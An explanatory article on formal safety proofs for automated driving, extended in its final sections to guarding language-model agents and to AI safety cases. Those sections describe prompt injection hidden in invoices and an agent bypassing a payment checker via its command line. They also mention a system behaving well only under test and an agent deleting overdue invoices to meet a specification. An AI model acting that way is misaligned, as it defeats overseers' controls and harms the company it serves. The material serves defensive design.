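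Readable names can also mislead. In the published formulas, aheadOf(SV, POV) means that the other vehicle (POV) is ahead of the subject vehicle (SV), the opposite of what most English speakers would expect. The module for keeping a lane is true if any part of the vehicle is in that lane, so a car straddling the line counts as keeping both lanes. The paper also defines a vehicle's speed along the road as v·sin θ and its sideways speed as v·cos θ. If θ is the angle between the vehicle and the road, as the text suggests, the two are swapped, and a car driving straight ahead would have no forward speed. The paper's plausible results suggest that this is only a printing error, but a company that copied the definition into its software would get the wrong speeds.

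In the institute's announcement, Hasuo compared requirements to contracts between information systems and society. Formulas suit this purpose because they fix what the words mean. But the researchers defined "danger" and "ahead" themselves, and the standard doesn't require carmakers to accept their definitions. For the formulas to work as a contract, carmakers and regulators would have to agree on these definitions and on the RSS values.

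### Light-weight methods and Imiron

Hasuo's slides on the website of the National Institute of Informatics distinguish "heavy-weight" proofs from "light-weight" methods. Heavy-weight proofs need a model of the car, which takes a lot of work to build because companies' existing simulation models are not mainly meant for logical proofs. Light-weight methods formalise only the requirement, which he calls feasible yet powerful. The ISO formulas are light-weight, since they need recorded positions and speeds but no model of the car.

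Hasuo's speaker biography for CONFEST 2026, a group of computer-science conferences, lists "model-less light-weight formal methods" among his interests. In May 2026 he was a keynote speaker at FM 2026, a formal methods conference in Tokyo. The title of his talk, "Cutting out FM Angles from the Jungle of Automated Driving", suggests that it was about selecting the parts of a disorderly field that formal methods can handle, but the programme gives no abstract, so the title is only weak evidence of what he argued.

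Hasuo is trying to bring this research to industry through Imiron, a company founded in August 2024, four months after the ISO formulas were announced. A JST grant for turning research into start-ups had helped to fund the formulas. Hasuo describes himself on his website as Imiron's founder and director, and the CONFEST biography also lists him as Chief Scientific Officer. The company consults on system development and offers software for data analysis and design.

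Imiron's best-documented customer is T2, a Japanese company that develops self-driving lorries for long-distance freight. In a joint press release, T2 (2025) announced that the two companies had started a project in August 2025 to support T2's application for Level 4 approval. T2 has to explain a huge amount of driving data to the transport ministry in a limited number of pages. It supplies the routes and scenarios, and Imiron writes the traffic rules and driving situations as formulas. Imiron then proves safety with methods from goal-aware RSS and organises the result into an argument that outsiders can follow. The companies say the method can handle merging and branching near toll gates, and they call the project the first in Japan to apply such proofs in real operation.

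The release announces the start of the work and reports no proof or approval. Imiron's task of turning scenarios into formulas closely resembles the work on ISO 34502, but the release doesn't mention the standard. The release documents a commercial use of the project's driving proofs but doesn't show whether any company uses the 24 scenario formulas.

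## Evidence on the learned components themselves

The scenario formulas, the safe-distance rule and the pull-over proof all take positions and speeds as given. A drone measured them for the recorded motorway traffic, but a car relies on perception software, much of which is learned. The decision module of a simplex architecture therefore compares the safe distance with an estimate of the gap ahead. If the estimate is 60 metres and the true gap is 50, the module may leave the planner in control after the rule's condition has already failed, and the theorem no longer guarantees safety.

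Hasuo acknowledged this problem in 2022 and named neural networks as a big source of such errors. A developer can recover the guarantee by stating how large the errors may be and building that much margin into the rule, but it is difficult to show that the errors stay within that bound.

### How an error bound lengthens the gap

Suppose that perception measures the distance to the car ahead with an error of at most ε_d, and that car's speed with an error of at most ε_v. In the worst case, the true gap is shorter than the measured one by ε_d, and the front car is slower than measured by ε_v and so stops sooner. If the subject vehicle knows its own speed exactly, it has to keep a measured gap of more than

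$$d_{\text{safe}}(v_r,\ \hat v_f-\varepsilon_v)+\varepsilon_d$$

where d_safe is the safe-distance formula and v̂_f is the measured speed of the front car. With the values from the earlier worked example, in which both cars drive at 25 m/s, the required gap grows as follows:

| Quality of perception | Measured gap needed |
|---|---|
| Exact | 58.2 m |
| Distance within 0.25 m, speed within 0.5 m/s | 60.0 m |
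| Distance within 2 m, speed within 2 m/s | 66.2 m |
| Distance within 0.05 m, but the object ahead might be stationary | 97.3 m |
| Exact, but the car ahead may go undetected for a second | 98.7 m |

At 25 m/s, each metre per second of speed error adds about three metres to the gap, while each metre of distance error adds one.

The larger increases in the required distance come from failures to classify or detect the object ahead, rather than from small measurement errors. If the software can't tell whether the object is moving, the car has to treat it as stationary, so the calculation can no longer subtract the 39 metres the front car would need to stop. If the detector loses the front car for a second, that second is added to the response time. No added margin can compensate for a detector that never finds the front car.

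In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model missed detections as a continuous-time Markov chain, in which the system enters and leaves the missed-detection state at random times. They model measurement noise as a Wiener process, a standard model of continuous random disturbance. They then analyse adaptive cruise control under both kinds of error without modelling the neural network. The analysis depends on the accuracy of the network's error rates, which still have to come from data.

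### Choosing actions that are safe in every possible situation

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues in the Waterloo group extended RSS to uncertain perception in *PURSS* (2020), short for "perceptual uncertainty aware RSS". RSS assigns a set of safe actions to every situation, so a perception error is a risk only if the wrong description of the situation permits an action that a correct description would forbid. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) presents this as a test criterion for perception software. For example, if the software reports that a slowly walking pedestrian is standing still, the error is harmless as long as the safe actions are the same in both cases.

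The method replaces the single description of the surroundings with a set of credible ones. A distance becomes an interval, and "pedestrian" might become "road user". An action counts as safe only if it is safe in every situation in the set.

In slides from about 2019, Czarnecki, in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, derived requirements for perception from this method:

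| Question for perception | Accuracy | Chance of being wrong | Share of driving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is anything blocking the lane? | Distance within 5 cm | One in a billion | 100% |
| Is the obstruction a vehicle to follow or a stationary object? | Distance within 25 cm, speed within 0.5 m/s | One in 10,000 | 90% |

For the remaining 10 per cent of the time, the car can act on the answer to the first question alone and treat whatever is ahead as stationary. At 25 m/s it then needs 97.3 metres instead of 60. This is slow but safe, and the car keeps a strong guarantee even with a weak classifier. Mistaking a stationary lorry for a moving one is also dangerous, so an error rate of one in 10,000 makes sense only if another layer catches the mistake in time.

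In *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (2021), Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues automated a similar idea for controllers in general. The team included members of both the Tokyo and Waterloo groups, and ERATO funded the work. They gave the position of a car ahead as motivation, but their worked example is a heater that must keep a swimming pool between 30 and 40 °C.

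The method starts with a bound on the sensor error and an Event-B model of a controller that is safe when its sensors are perfect. In the water-heating example, it then gives the model a true temperature and a perceived one. The controller decides based on the perceived temperature, and its actions change the true one. With an error of up to 3 degrees, the sensor may read 29 when the water is at 32. The original controller may then heat by up to 11 degrees, aiming for 40, which could bring the water to 43.

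The tool repairs this by restricting the controller to actions that work for every possible true temperature. When the reading is 29 degrees, the water is between 26 and 32 degrees, so the controller may heat it by 4 to 8 degrees, which always leaves it between 30 and 40.

Kobayashi and colleagues also calculated the largest sensor error the heater could tolerate. They added an energy-saving rule that forbids changing water already in the right range by more than 4 degrees. With an error of up to Δ, the same reading can come from water at 30 − 2Δ or at 30 degrees. The controller would have to heat by at least 2Δ in the first case and by at most 4 degrees in the second, so Δ can't exceed 2 degrees. If the tool may drop the energy-saving rule in doubtful cases, the only remaining limit is that the range of possible temperatures, which is 2Δ wide, must fit into the 10 permitted degrees. The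 tolerable error then rises to 5 degrees.

The same calculation could help a carmaker choose a sensor, but the method is harder to apply to a car. It covers systems that change in discrete steps, and it requires the sensor error to stay within the bound at every step and not build up over time. Driving software, however, often tracks objects across many images and can carry an error forward. The number of cases can also grow quickly, from up to seven for a repaired controller with three rules to as many as 2,047 for one with eleven, although the tool removes cases that can't occur.

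### Justifying the bound

Anyone who uses these methods with a neural network has to show that the network stays within its error bound. Testing can show this only statistically. By the same calculation as for random inputs in falsification, showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent test cases without an error, and showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion. Successive camera images show nearly the same scene, so a drive produces far fewer independent cases than images. At one independent case per second, three billion cases take about 95 years of driving, and retraining the network restarts the count, as with test mileage.

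The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) proposed treating perception as measurement and estimating its uncertainty from the factors that influence it. Czarnecki lists seven factors in his slides, including gaps in the development data, sensor noise, difficult scenes and differences between where developers collected the data and where the car drives. For difficult scenes, he proposes measurable substitutes such as distance, visibility and how much of an object is hidden. A developer can estimate how accuracy falls as visibility gets worse, but some other factors, such as an unforeseen kind of vehicle, are hard to quantify.

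A network can also estimate its own uncertainty. The slides describe a method that compares several predictions for the same image and distinguishes two reasons for doubt. Entropy, written H, measures how undecided a prediction is. For a yes-or-no question, it is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split. The doubt that comes from the network's lack of knowledge is

$$H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

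Suppose one prediction is "certainly a pedestrian" and another is "certainly not". Their average is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction has an entropy of 0. The difference of 1 bit means the network probably saw too few similar images in training. If both predictions are even splits, the difference is 0 and the image itself is ambiguous, perhaps because of fog. More training data can help only in the first case.

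These estimates are useful as warnings, but they also come from a learned system. A network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer about an object unlike anything in its training data. Czarnecki concluded that detection of such unfamiliar inputs was still far from useful in practice, and that developers could not assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires. He saw a use for machine learning in anticipating risks further ahead. Networks have improved greatly since 2019, so his verdict on detection may be out of date. The requirement of three billion test cases comes from statistics, though, so a more accurate network needs just as many.

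More recent work often accepts a weaker guarantee. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky, 2024) uses a group of neural networks to estimate the state of the traffic ahead from camera images, and conformal prediction to bound the error. In basic conformal prediction, a developer runs the network on labelled images not used in training and records the errors. If 95 per cent of the errors are below two metres, the error on a new image will be below two metres with a probability of about 95 per cent. This holds for any network, however complex, provided that the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones.

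The controller then plans for every distance within the bounds. In a realistic simulator, the system of Li and colleagues effectively tracked its target speed and kept safe distances, including in conditions outside its training data. The result outside the training data is encouraging, but conformal prediction does not guarantee it, because its condition on the source of the images does not hold there. A 95 per cent bound is also very loose for driving, since at ten images a second the error would exceed it every two seconds on average. Reducing the rate of such errors to one in a billion by the same method would take about a billion labelled images.

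*Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart et al., 2022) applies a similar compromise to RSS. A developer chooses a risk threshold, and the method computes a safety margin large enough to keep the probability that the true RSS margin exceeds it below that threshold. Regulators would have to state how much risk they accept, which may be more honest than choosing a hard bound that nobody can verify. The computed margin is still wrong if the perception software supplies wrong probabilities.

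The problem remained open in September 2026, when *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defined a "runtime perception correction problem". The inputs are a controller proved safe under perfect perception and a neural network whose errors depend on environmental conditions, such as fog that hides the lane markings. The task is to find a new controller that is safe in every environment from a given set. The new controller should also change the original behaviour as little as possible, since otherwise braking to a halt at every opportunity would be a solution. The guarantee again depends on a description of the environment, so someone has to check that the actual conditions belong to the given set.

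### Neural networks as controllers

In the work described so far, the network measures and a conventional program decides. A network can also be the controller, for example by choosing the acceleration from the measured gap and speeds. Falsification works on such a system as on any other, and the project's 2019 bandit study included one. Hasuo also co-wrote *FalsifAI*, a 2022 paper that uses coverage criteria to guide the search. These criteria measure how much of the network's internal behaviour over time the tests have exercised, which steers the search towards inputs that make the network behave in new ways.

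A falsifier finds unsafe runs but does not repair the controller. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AUTOREPAIR*, tried to automate the repair as well. Their tool works in five steps:

1. It simulates the system on many random inputs and checks each run against an STL specification.
2. For each unsafe run, it finds the stretch of time that caused the violation.
3. An evolutionary search looks for a "patch", a short replacement for the controller's commands that makes the run safe while changing the commands as little as possible.
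4. The tool reruns the simulation with the patch and repeats the search if another violation follows.
5. It retrains the network with the repaired runs added to its data.

In a car-following example, the network brakes too late, and the patch makes the braking start earlier. As in the avoidability test for Mazda's planner, the search looks for a small change that would have prevented the failure. But it changes the commands instead of the weights, so it gives an engineer a correct example to train on even though the network's weights have no individual meaning.

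The search usually finds several patches, so the researchers compared choosing the one that is only just safe, the one closest to the original commands, and a random safe one. They tested six controllers, two each for adaptive cruise control, an engine's fuel supply and the water level in a tank. They retrained each controller using 10,000 simulated runs and tested it on 1,000 new ones. The table gives the percentage of safe test runs.

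| Controller | Original | Only just safe | Closest to original | Random safe patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4 | 76.0 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1 | 96.7 | 81.9 | 72.3 |
| Fuel control 1 | 85.4 | 83.7 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
| Fuel control 2 | 85.5 | 91.9 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 92.5 |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.1 |

Each way of choosing the patches improved four controllers and made two worse. The worst result was for the first cruise controller, whose unsafe runs rose from 26 to 240 per thousand. Lyu and colleagues suggest the quality of the retraining as one cause and recommend adjusting its settings or choosing the patches differently.

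The results are better if an engineer tries all three methods and keeps the best. For every controller, the method that did best on the 10,000 retraining runs also did best on the new runs, so the engineer could have chosen it without looking at the test results. All six controllers would then have improved, by 0.4 to 14.2 percentage points. The gains for the first cruise controller and the second water tank are only five and four runs in a thousand, which could be chance.

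Even with the best choice, 33 of 1,000 runs of the second cruise controller were unsafe. A run is unsafe if it violates the specification, which requires both a minimum distance and a speed of at most 30, so an unsafe run is not necessarily a crash. Repair was also slow, averaging about nine minutes per unsafe run of this controller, so repairing all 1,800 amounts to more than eleven days of computing on one machine. The researchers reported little loss in other qualities such as speed and comfort, with some exceptions, including a larger fuel error in one of the engine controllers.

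The networks were tiny for driving software, with three hidden layers of 5 to 30 units each. They received distances and speeds directly, so the experiment tested decisions, not perception. It also relied on the assumption that the controller's decisions caused every violation. In a real car, a late reaction might come from late detection, and retraining the controller would then target the wrong component.

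AutoRepair was not an ERATO project, although one of its authors, Zhenya Zhang, had led the bandit study. JST's Mirai programme helped fund AutoRepair and also supported Engineerable AI, a project separate from ERATO MMSD that develops ways to correct chosen errors of a network without disturbing what it already does correctly. Fuyuki Ishikawa, who led the ERATO group on testing and machine learning, also led Engineerable AI.

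The first cruise controller shows why repairing a network is worth attempting. Ordinary retraining changes all of a network's weights and can introduce errors that an average hides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians. After retraining, it finds 60 of those but misses 50 others that it previously found. Total misses fall to 90, but a safety case that relied on detecting those 50 now has a gap. A developer therefore has to count the errors that a repair removes and introduces, and weigh them by severity, since missing a pedestrian matters more than mistaking a car for a van. A repair that passes this check removes known failures, but it establishes nothing about images outside the test set, so it does not supply the error bound that a distance rule needs.

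### A complete driving system in simulation

Testing the whole car is another way to measure the effect of learned components. In May 2025, the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST) announced a study that did this for Autoware, an open-source driving system. Customised versions of Autoware already provide services on public roads. CREST, another JST programme, funded the study, which was also separate from ERATO MMSD. According to JAIST's *New Verification Framework Uncovers Safety Lapses in Self-Driving System Autoware*, the researchers wrote traffic situations in a scenario language, a monitor recorded each simulated drive, and a checker compared the recording with the safety standard of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. The group's page, Formal Method and Autonomous Driving, states that the checker tests properties in linear temporal logic, which is related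 to STL but has no numerical time limits.

The study covered three situations from the carmakers' framework: another car cutting in, the car ahead swerving out of the lane, and the car ahead braking suddenly. The researchers used the association's careful-driver model as a pass mark, which the STL formulas for ISO 34502 lack.

Autoware did not consistently reach the pass mark. It sometimes failed to avoid collisions at high speed and when other cars moved sideways abruptly. The researchers traced many of these failures to its predictions of other cars' movements, because the software often predicted slow, gradual lane changes. For example, if a neighbouring car is one metre from the lane boundary and the software predicts that it will drift across at 0.5 m/s, the predicted crossing is two seconds away. If the car actually moves at 2 m/s, it crosses after half a second, and a subject vehicle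 at 25 m/s covers 37.5 metres in the 1.5-second difference. The distance rule would not help a planner that does not yet treat the other car as being in its lane. RSS also checks sideways distance and speed, so a supervisor of the kind Hasuo's group simulated might have reacted sooner, provided that perception measured the sideways speed correctly.

The researchers also compared Autoware using only lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, with Autoware using both lidar and cameras. Lidar alone generally did better in these situations. The researchers suggest that inaccurate object detection by the camera's machine-learning software added noise to the combined result. An extra sensor can therefore make a car less safe if the software relies on it too heavily.

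This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it. Software that finds objects in lidar data often uses neural networks too, so the study did not compare a learned system with a non-learned one. The camera images came from a simulator, and a network may do worse on artificial images than on real ones. Cameras also supply information that lidar lacks, such as the colour of a traffic light, but that information did not matter in these three situations. The researchers plan to add junctions, pedestrians, weather and road conditions, which could change the ranking of the sensors.

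Hasuo's 2022 account mentions a different use for two sensors, checking their data for inconsistencies. If the camera software reports a car at 40 metres and the lidar software reports it at 55, the decision module can act on the shorter distance until they agree. The car will then sometimes brake for objects that don't exist, but the safety argument no longer depends on both detectors being right about the distance to the car ahead.

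Autoware's separate stages let researchers trace the failures to prediction and exchange one set of sensors for another. A single network that goes from sensor data to a trajectory could be tested on the same scenarios with the same pass mark, but a collision would show only that the network had failed. Developers would have no predicted lane change to inspect and no measured distance to which they could attach an error bound. The JAIST group has also proposed a safety shield that uses online model checking, in which software examines possible future states during the drive before the car carries out a decision. Such a shield could also supervise a single network but, like an RSS supervisor, would need separate perception software.

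## What carries over to AI systems with no fixed task

A supervisor that follows a proved rule can keep a car safe whatever its planner does, even if the planner is a single network that nobody can inspect. A similar supervisor might contain the mistakes of a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses one action after another, such as opening a web page, editing a file or sending an email, to carry out whatever task a user describes. Whether it could depends on how much the proofs rely on features of driving. The comparison below is an inference from the driving results and does not come from Hasuo's group.

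### What the driving proofs relied on

The proofs use few quantities, and physics governs how they change. The safe-distance rule needs one gap and two speeds, and the pull-over rule needs sixteen values for its four cars. The harm is also simple to write as a formula, since a collision occurs when a gap reaches zero.

A car can nearly always fall back on braking, since a stopped car is usually safer than a moving one that nobody controls. RSS can also assume limits on what other drivers do, because traffic law and physics support those limits. For example, tyres on a dry road keep an ordinary car from braking much harder than 10 m/s², however badly it is driven.

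The proofs also assume that a car's planner can affect the world only through steering, throttle and brakes. A supervisor that controls these three can therefore overrule everything the planner does.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company asks a language-model agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices in a mailbox, compares them with the company's orders and instructs the bank's software to make transfers. It also has a web browser and a command line, because some suppliers post invoices on their own sites in awkward formats.

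The full state of this task includes the mailbox, the order records, every web page the agent might open and the beliefs of everyone it writes to. No equation predicts how a supplier will react to an email. But one part of the state is small and exact, because the bank's software records every transfer to the penny. For that part, the company can write a rule:

$$\Box\,\bigl(\text{transfer}(x,a)\;\rightarrow\; a\in L\;\wedge\; s+x\le 5000\bigr)$$

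Here x is the amount in pounds, a is the receiving account, L is a list of approved accounts, and s is the total already sent that day. A small program between the agent and the bank refuses any transfer that would break the rule. A short induction proves that the company never sends more than £5,000 in a day. The total starts at zero, and the program allows a transfer only if the new total is at most £5,000. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, so the limit holds even if the agent misreads an invoice or tries to empty the account.

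Timing errors can defeat the rule, as they can in a car. If the total is £3,000 and the agent requests two transfers of £2,000 at the same instant, a careless program might check both against the old total and approve them, bringing the total to £7,000. The program must finish one transfer before it checks the next. The guarantee also depends on how well the limit is chosen. If nobody looks at the account from Friday to Sunday, the agent can lose £15,000 without breaking the rule.

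The harm is harder to define in a formula than a collision. The formula limits how much money leaves the company but doesn't rule out a wrong payment, such as £400 to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived. The agent could also harm the company without moving any money, for example by sending one supplier another supplier's prices. A rule against this would need a formula that is true exactly when a message reveals something confidential, which is as hard to write as a formula for whether an image contains a pedestrian.

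Refusing a transfer and leaving it for a person is a good fallback here, since a late payment does little harm. But the right fallback depends on the task. If the company asks the same agent to move its customer database to a new server overnight, stopping halfway may leave some orders on neither machine. Engineers can create a fallback for the move by keeping a complete copy of the old database, but they can't take back an email once the agent has sent it.

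The largest difference is in what others may do. Few reckless drivers study the safe-distance formula to find a manoeuvre that defeats it, but criminals on the open internet do the equivalent. One might send an email in a supplier's name with new bank details, or hide instructions to the agent in an invoice. An attacker can write any text, with no physical limit like the one tyre grip places on how a car can move.

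If the bank password is stored on a machine the agent can reach, the agent could also use its command line to write a script that contacts the bank directly, bypassing the checking program. The company therefore has to keep the password inside the checking program and keep the list L out of the agent's reach. With those precautions, the black-box argument from driving carries over to the spending limit, but not to the rest of the task, where the agent makes most of its judgements.

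### Enforcing written rules while an agent runs

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for writing rules of this kind and software that enforces them while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as the agent starting a financial transaction. The condition limits when the rule applies, for example to amounts above a threshold. The enforcement is the action taken when the condition is met, such as asking the user to confirm. The paper applies the language to agents that run code, embodied agents and automated driving, and evaluates it on three datasets.

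A rule in AgentSpec, like an RSS rule, pairs a condition with a response, but an RSS rule also comes with a proof that the response is sufficient. An AgentSpec rule's trigger, condition and enforcement don't establish that harm can't follow, so that needs a separate argument. For example, if the threshold for confirmation is £1,000, an agent that splits a payment of £4,500 into five transfers of £900 never triggers the rule. The daily limit catches this because its condition includes the running total. Whoever wrote it had to ask which state the rule must remember, and attempting a proof forces that question.

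An AgentSpec rule can be enforced by asking the user or by making the agent examine its own behaviour. Self-examination may catch accidental errors, but it leaves the decision to the same language model that caused the problem. The simplex architecture likewise loses its guarantee when a learned component decides when to switch.

In experiments with rule enforcement, the violation rate measures how often the agent breaks the written rules, so an enforcer can reach zero with a poor set of rules or by blocking everything. The share of tasks the agent still completes and the burden on people are therefore as important as the violation rate. If the payment agent makes 200 transfers a day and 60 need confirmation, checking each of those for a minute takes a person an hour a day, and approving them all without reading removes the safeguard.

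### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, made the most developed case for extending this kind of proof to AI in general. They define a guaranteed safe AI system by three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. The world model should cover every future effect that matters for the specification and err on the side of caution where it is uncertain.

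Their argument begins with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing also can't rule out that a system recognises the test and behaves well only then. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had a deeper theory.

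Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. The driving work would fall on it roughly as follows:

| Level | Kind of verifier | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A tool that chooses each test from the system's earlier responses | Falsification; the searches of Mazda's planner |
| 5 | The same, but the tool also uses the system's internal states | Coverage-guided search of neural-network controllers |
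| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, including a formal proof | The pull-over rule |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check | The safe-distance rule |

They consider only Levels 8 to 10 strong guarantees. By that standard, the project's searches of the Mazda planner provide no guarantee, although they gave Mazda's engineers the most concrete faults to examine.

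Dalrymple and colleagues use automated driving as one of their examples. Their car has a full rulebook for stated scenarios and a backup system with fewer rules and weaker assumptions. Monitors check during the drive whether the assumptions hold and switch to the backup if they don't. Hasuo's layered design for the pull-over has the same structure, so the example is evidence that the approach suits cars, where much of it already existed.

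One proposal for modelling people is to use a world model that permits a whole set of behaviours and a verifier that checks every one of them. RSS already does this for the car ahead, which may brake at any rate up to b_max, 8 m/s². For the payment agent, the set would have to include every email that anyone could write. A specification could then be verified only if its truth didn't depend on what the emails contain. The spending limit meets this condition, but a requirement that the agent never be deceived does not.

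Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications get harder to write as a system's work becomes more open-ended. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could substitute a specification that is easier to write, but a capable system may satisfy it without achieving its purpose. For example, a payment agent required to leave no invoice overdue might delete the overdue ones.

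They draw part of their answer from 2022 work on verified AI by Seshia and others, which recommends specifying the whole system instead of each part. Nobody can write a formula for correct object detection, but "the car does not collide" is easy to write. Seshia and colleagues then propose inferring what each part must do, so that the system can still be verified piece by piece. The ERATO theorems fit this advice, but they still depend on a detector that nobody can prove correct. Similarly, it is possible to prove that the payment agent stays within its spending limit, but not that it reads invoices correctly.

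A small calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues shows how uncertainty about the model weakens a proof. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is really safe with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ε is one in 10,000, the bound is 99 per cent for a task of 100 steps and about 37 per cent for one of 10,000 steps. A long-running agent therefore needs a far more accurate model than a short manoeuvre. In practice ε is a guess, because nobody has a method for measuring how often a model of the open internet is wrong.

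### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple tried to put these ideas into practice as director of the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme began in mid-2024 with a plan for "gatekeepers", systems that would check a powerful AI's outputs against a mathematical model. The AI would act in safety-critical fields only through a gatekeeper, and successful demonstrations were meant to persuade governments to require gatekeepers everywhere.

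ARIA dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the needed abilities anyway. By May 2026 Nora Ammann had succeeded him as director, and he had become a technical adviser. In that month's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, she added that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

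The programme still has £59 million. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, it now aims to build tools that many AI agents can use to produce formally verified software and models. ARIA has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. It cancelled a planned second funding round for physical applications, but the first-round projects continue, and energy grids and supply chains remain among its longer-term goals.

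These decisions are weak evidence about whether proofs about general AI are possible, because ARIA changed course for reasons of timing and politics. They do change what the programme can show, since the original plan was to guarantee what a powerful AI does. Most of the current work has AI write a program together with a proof, and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects the proof. Nobody has to trust the AI, so it can remain a black box. Dalrymple also expects the checker's feedback to be harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

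ERATO MMSD moved from software to physical machines, whereas ARIA has turned to software. On the evidence from driving, ARIA's choice is sensible, because the rules of a program are exact and need no estimate of tyre grip. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence research programme in which expert testers mounted sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The verified components, among them a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood the attacks. The difficulty was the human effort that proofs require, which has grown steeply with the size of the system.

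An AI that wrote the proofs could also remove much of the expert labour that hundreds of RSS rules for driving would require, provided that a theorem prover checked the proofs. People would still have to read the scenario and its assumptions. Ammann makes the same point about her own programme, where trust depends on the specifications and what surrounds them.

### Objections and replies

Sceptics point to the difference between a model and the world. Engineers used formal methods on part of the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could show that the design had no errors of a certain kind, but not prove that the rover would land. Even after years of investment, automated cars don't come with a proof that they won't crash. On this view, people who expect proofs about much less orderly systems are ignoring the best available precedent.

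The ERATO results support the sceptics. After more than eight years, the project had theorems about a few driving scenarios, assuming that perception is accurate within a bound. The theorems help in arguing that a car is safe, but they are short-range guarantees about simplified traffic. The bridge example also fits the sceptics' view, since structural engineers mostly work with estimates and generous margins, and bridges became safer through better theory rather than proofs.

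A second objection is that the most serious dangers involve people and living things, which are too complex to model. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Proving that a machine for making DNA can never produce a dangerous virus would seem to require a model of the human body, with its tens of trillions of cells, over months or years. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that building such a model would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker supports verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety. He also expects that developers who offered it instead of generally capable AI would lose to their competitors.

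Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They add that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, this would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The last reply is the weakest, because a dangerous AI might act effectively on knowledge that nobody can extract from it, just as a skilled driver gets through heavy traffic without a model that anyone could audit.

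Their better reply is to choose easier targets, such as machines that provably admit nobody without the right credentials, or DNA synthesisers that provably refuse to make certain known pathogens. Checking a sequence against a list needs no model of the body, though it would miss a new virus. Other proponents make a similar point about software in general. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, but engineers don't need one if they design their programs so that proof is feasible. RSS took this route in 2017, with a correctness proof for a simple braking response instead of for the planner.

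Both sides largely agree on another problem, which is how to tell whether a proof applies to the machine in use. A customer who talks to an AI system over the internet can't see which model is answering. Dalrymple and colleagues expected proofs to let parties cooperate with little trust in one another, whereas sceptics think each proof would need constant physical inspection to back it. Ammann's list of open problems includes how an outside party can know that a proof belongs to a given system. The problem is milder for carmakers, because a regulator can take a car off the production line and test its brakes.

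### Safety cases without a theorem

Developers of general AI have meanwhile adopted the safety case, the document the driving proofs were meant to fit into. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* recommends that AI companies write safety cases for their systems, as companies in aviation and nuclear power already do. A safety case doesn't have to contain a proof. In an early research plan, AISI, the British government's institute for evaluating AI, judged that it was enough to show that the models of the time lacked the abilities needed for severe harm. That argument fails once a model acquires those abilities.

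On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published initial guidelines for its training runs. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted it could soon match aviation's rigour, because new abilities emerge unpredictably at each level of capability.

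卜 reported the details in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The documentation covers the training, the sandbox that isolates the model, and monitoring. A colleague outside the main effort writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps, and the training team has to answer it. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist, can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if a priority alert is not answered by a deadline.

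| | RSS in a car's safety case | OpenAI's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One car in a stated operational design domain | One training run |
| Main evidence | A theorem, with tests of brakes and perception | Reviews of training data, attacks on the sandbox, monitoring |
| What triggers the fallback | The gap reaches a calculated distance | A priority alert passes its deadline |
| Fallback | The proper response | Pausing the run |

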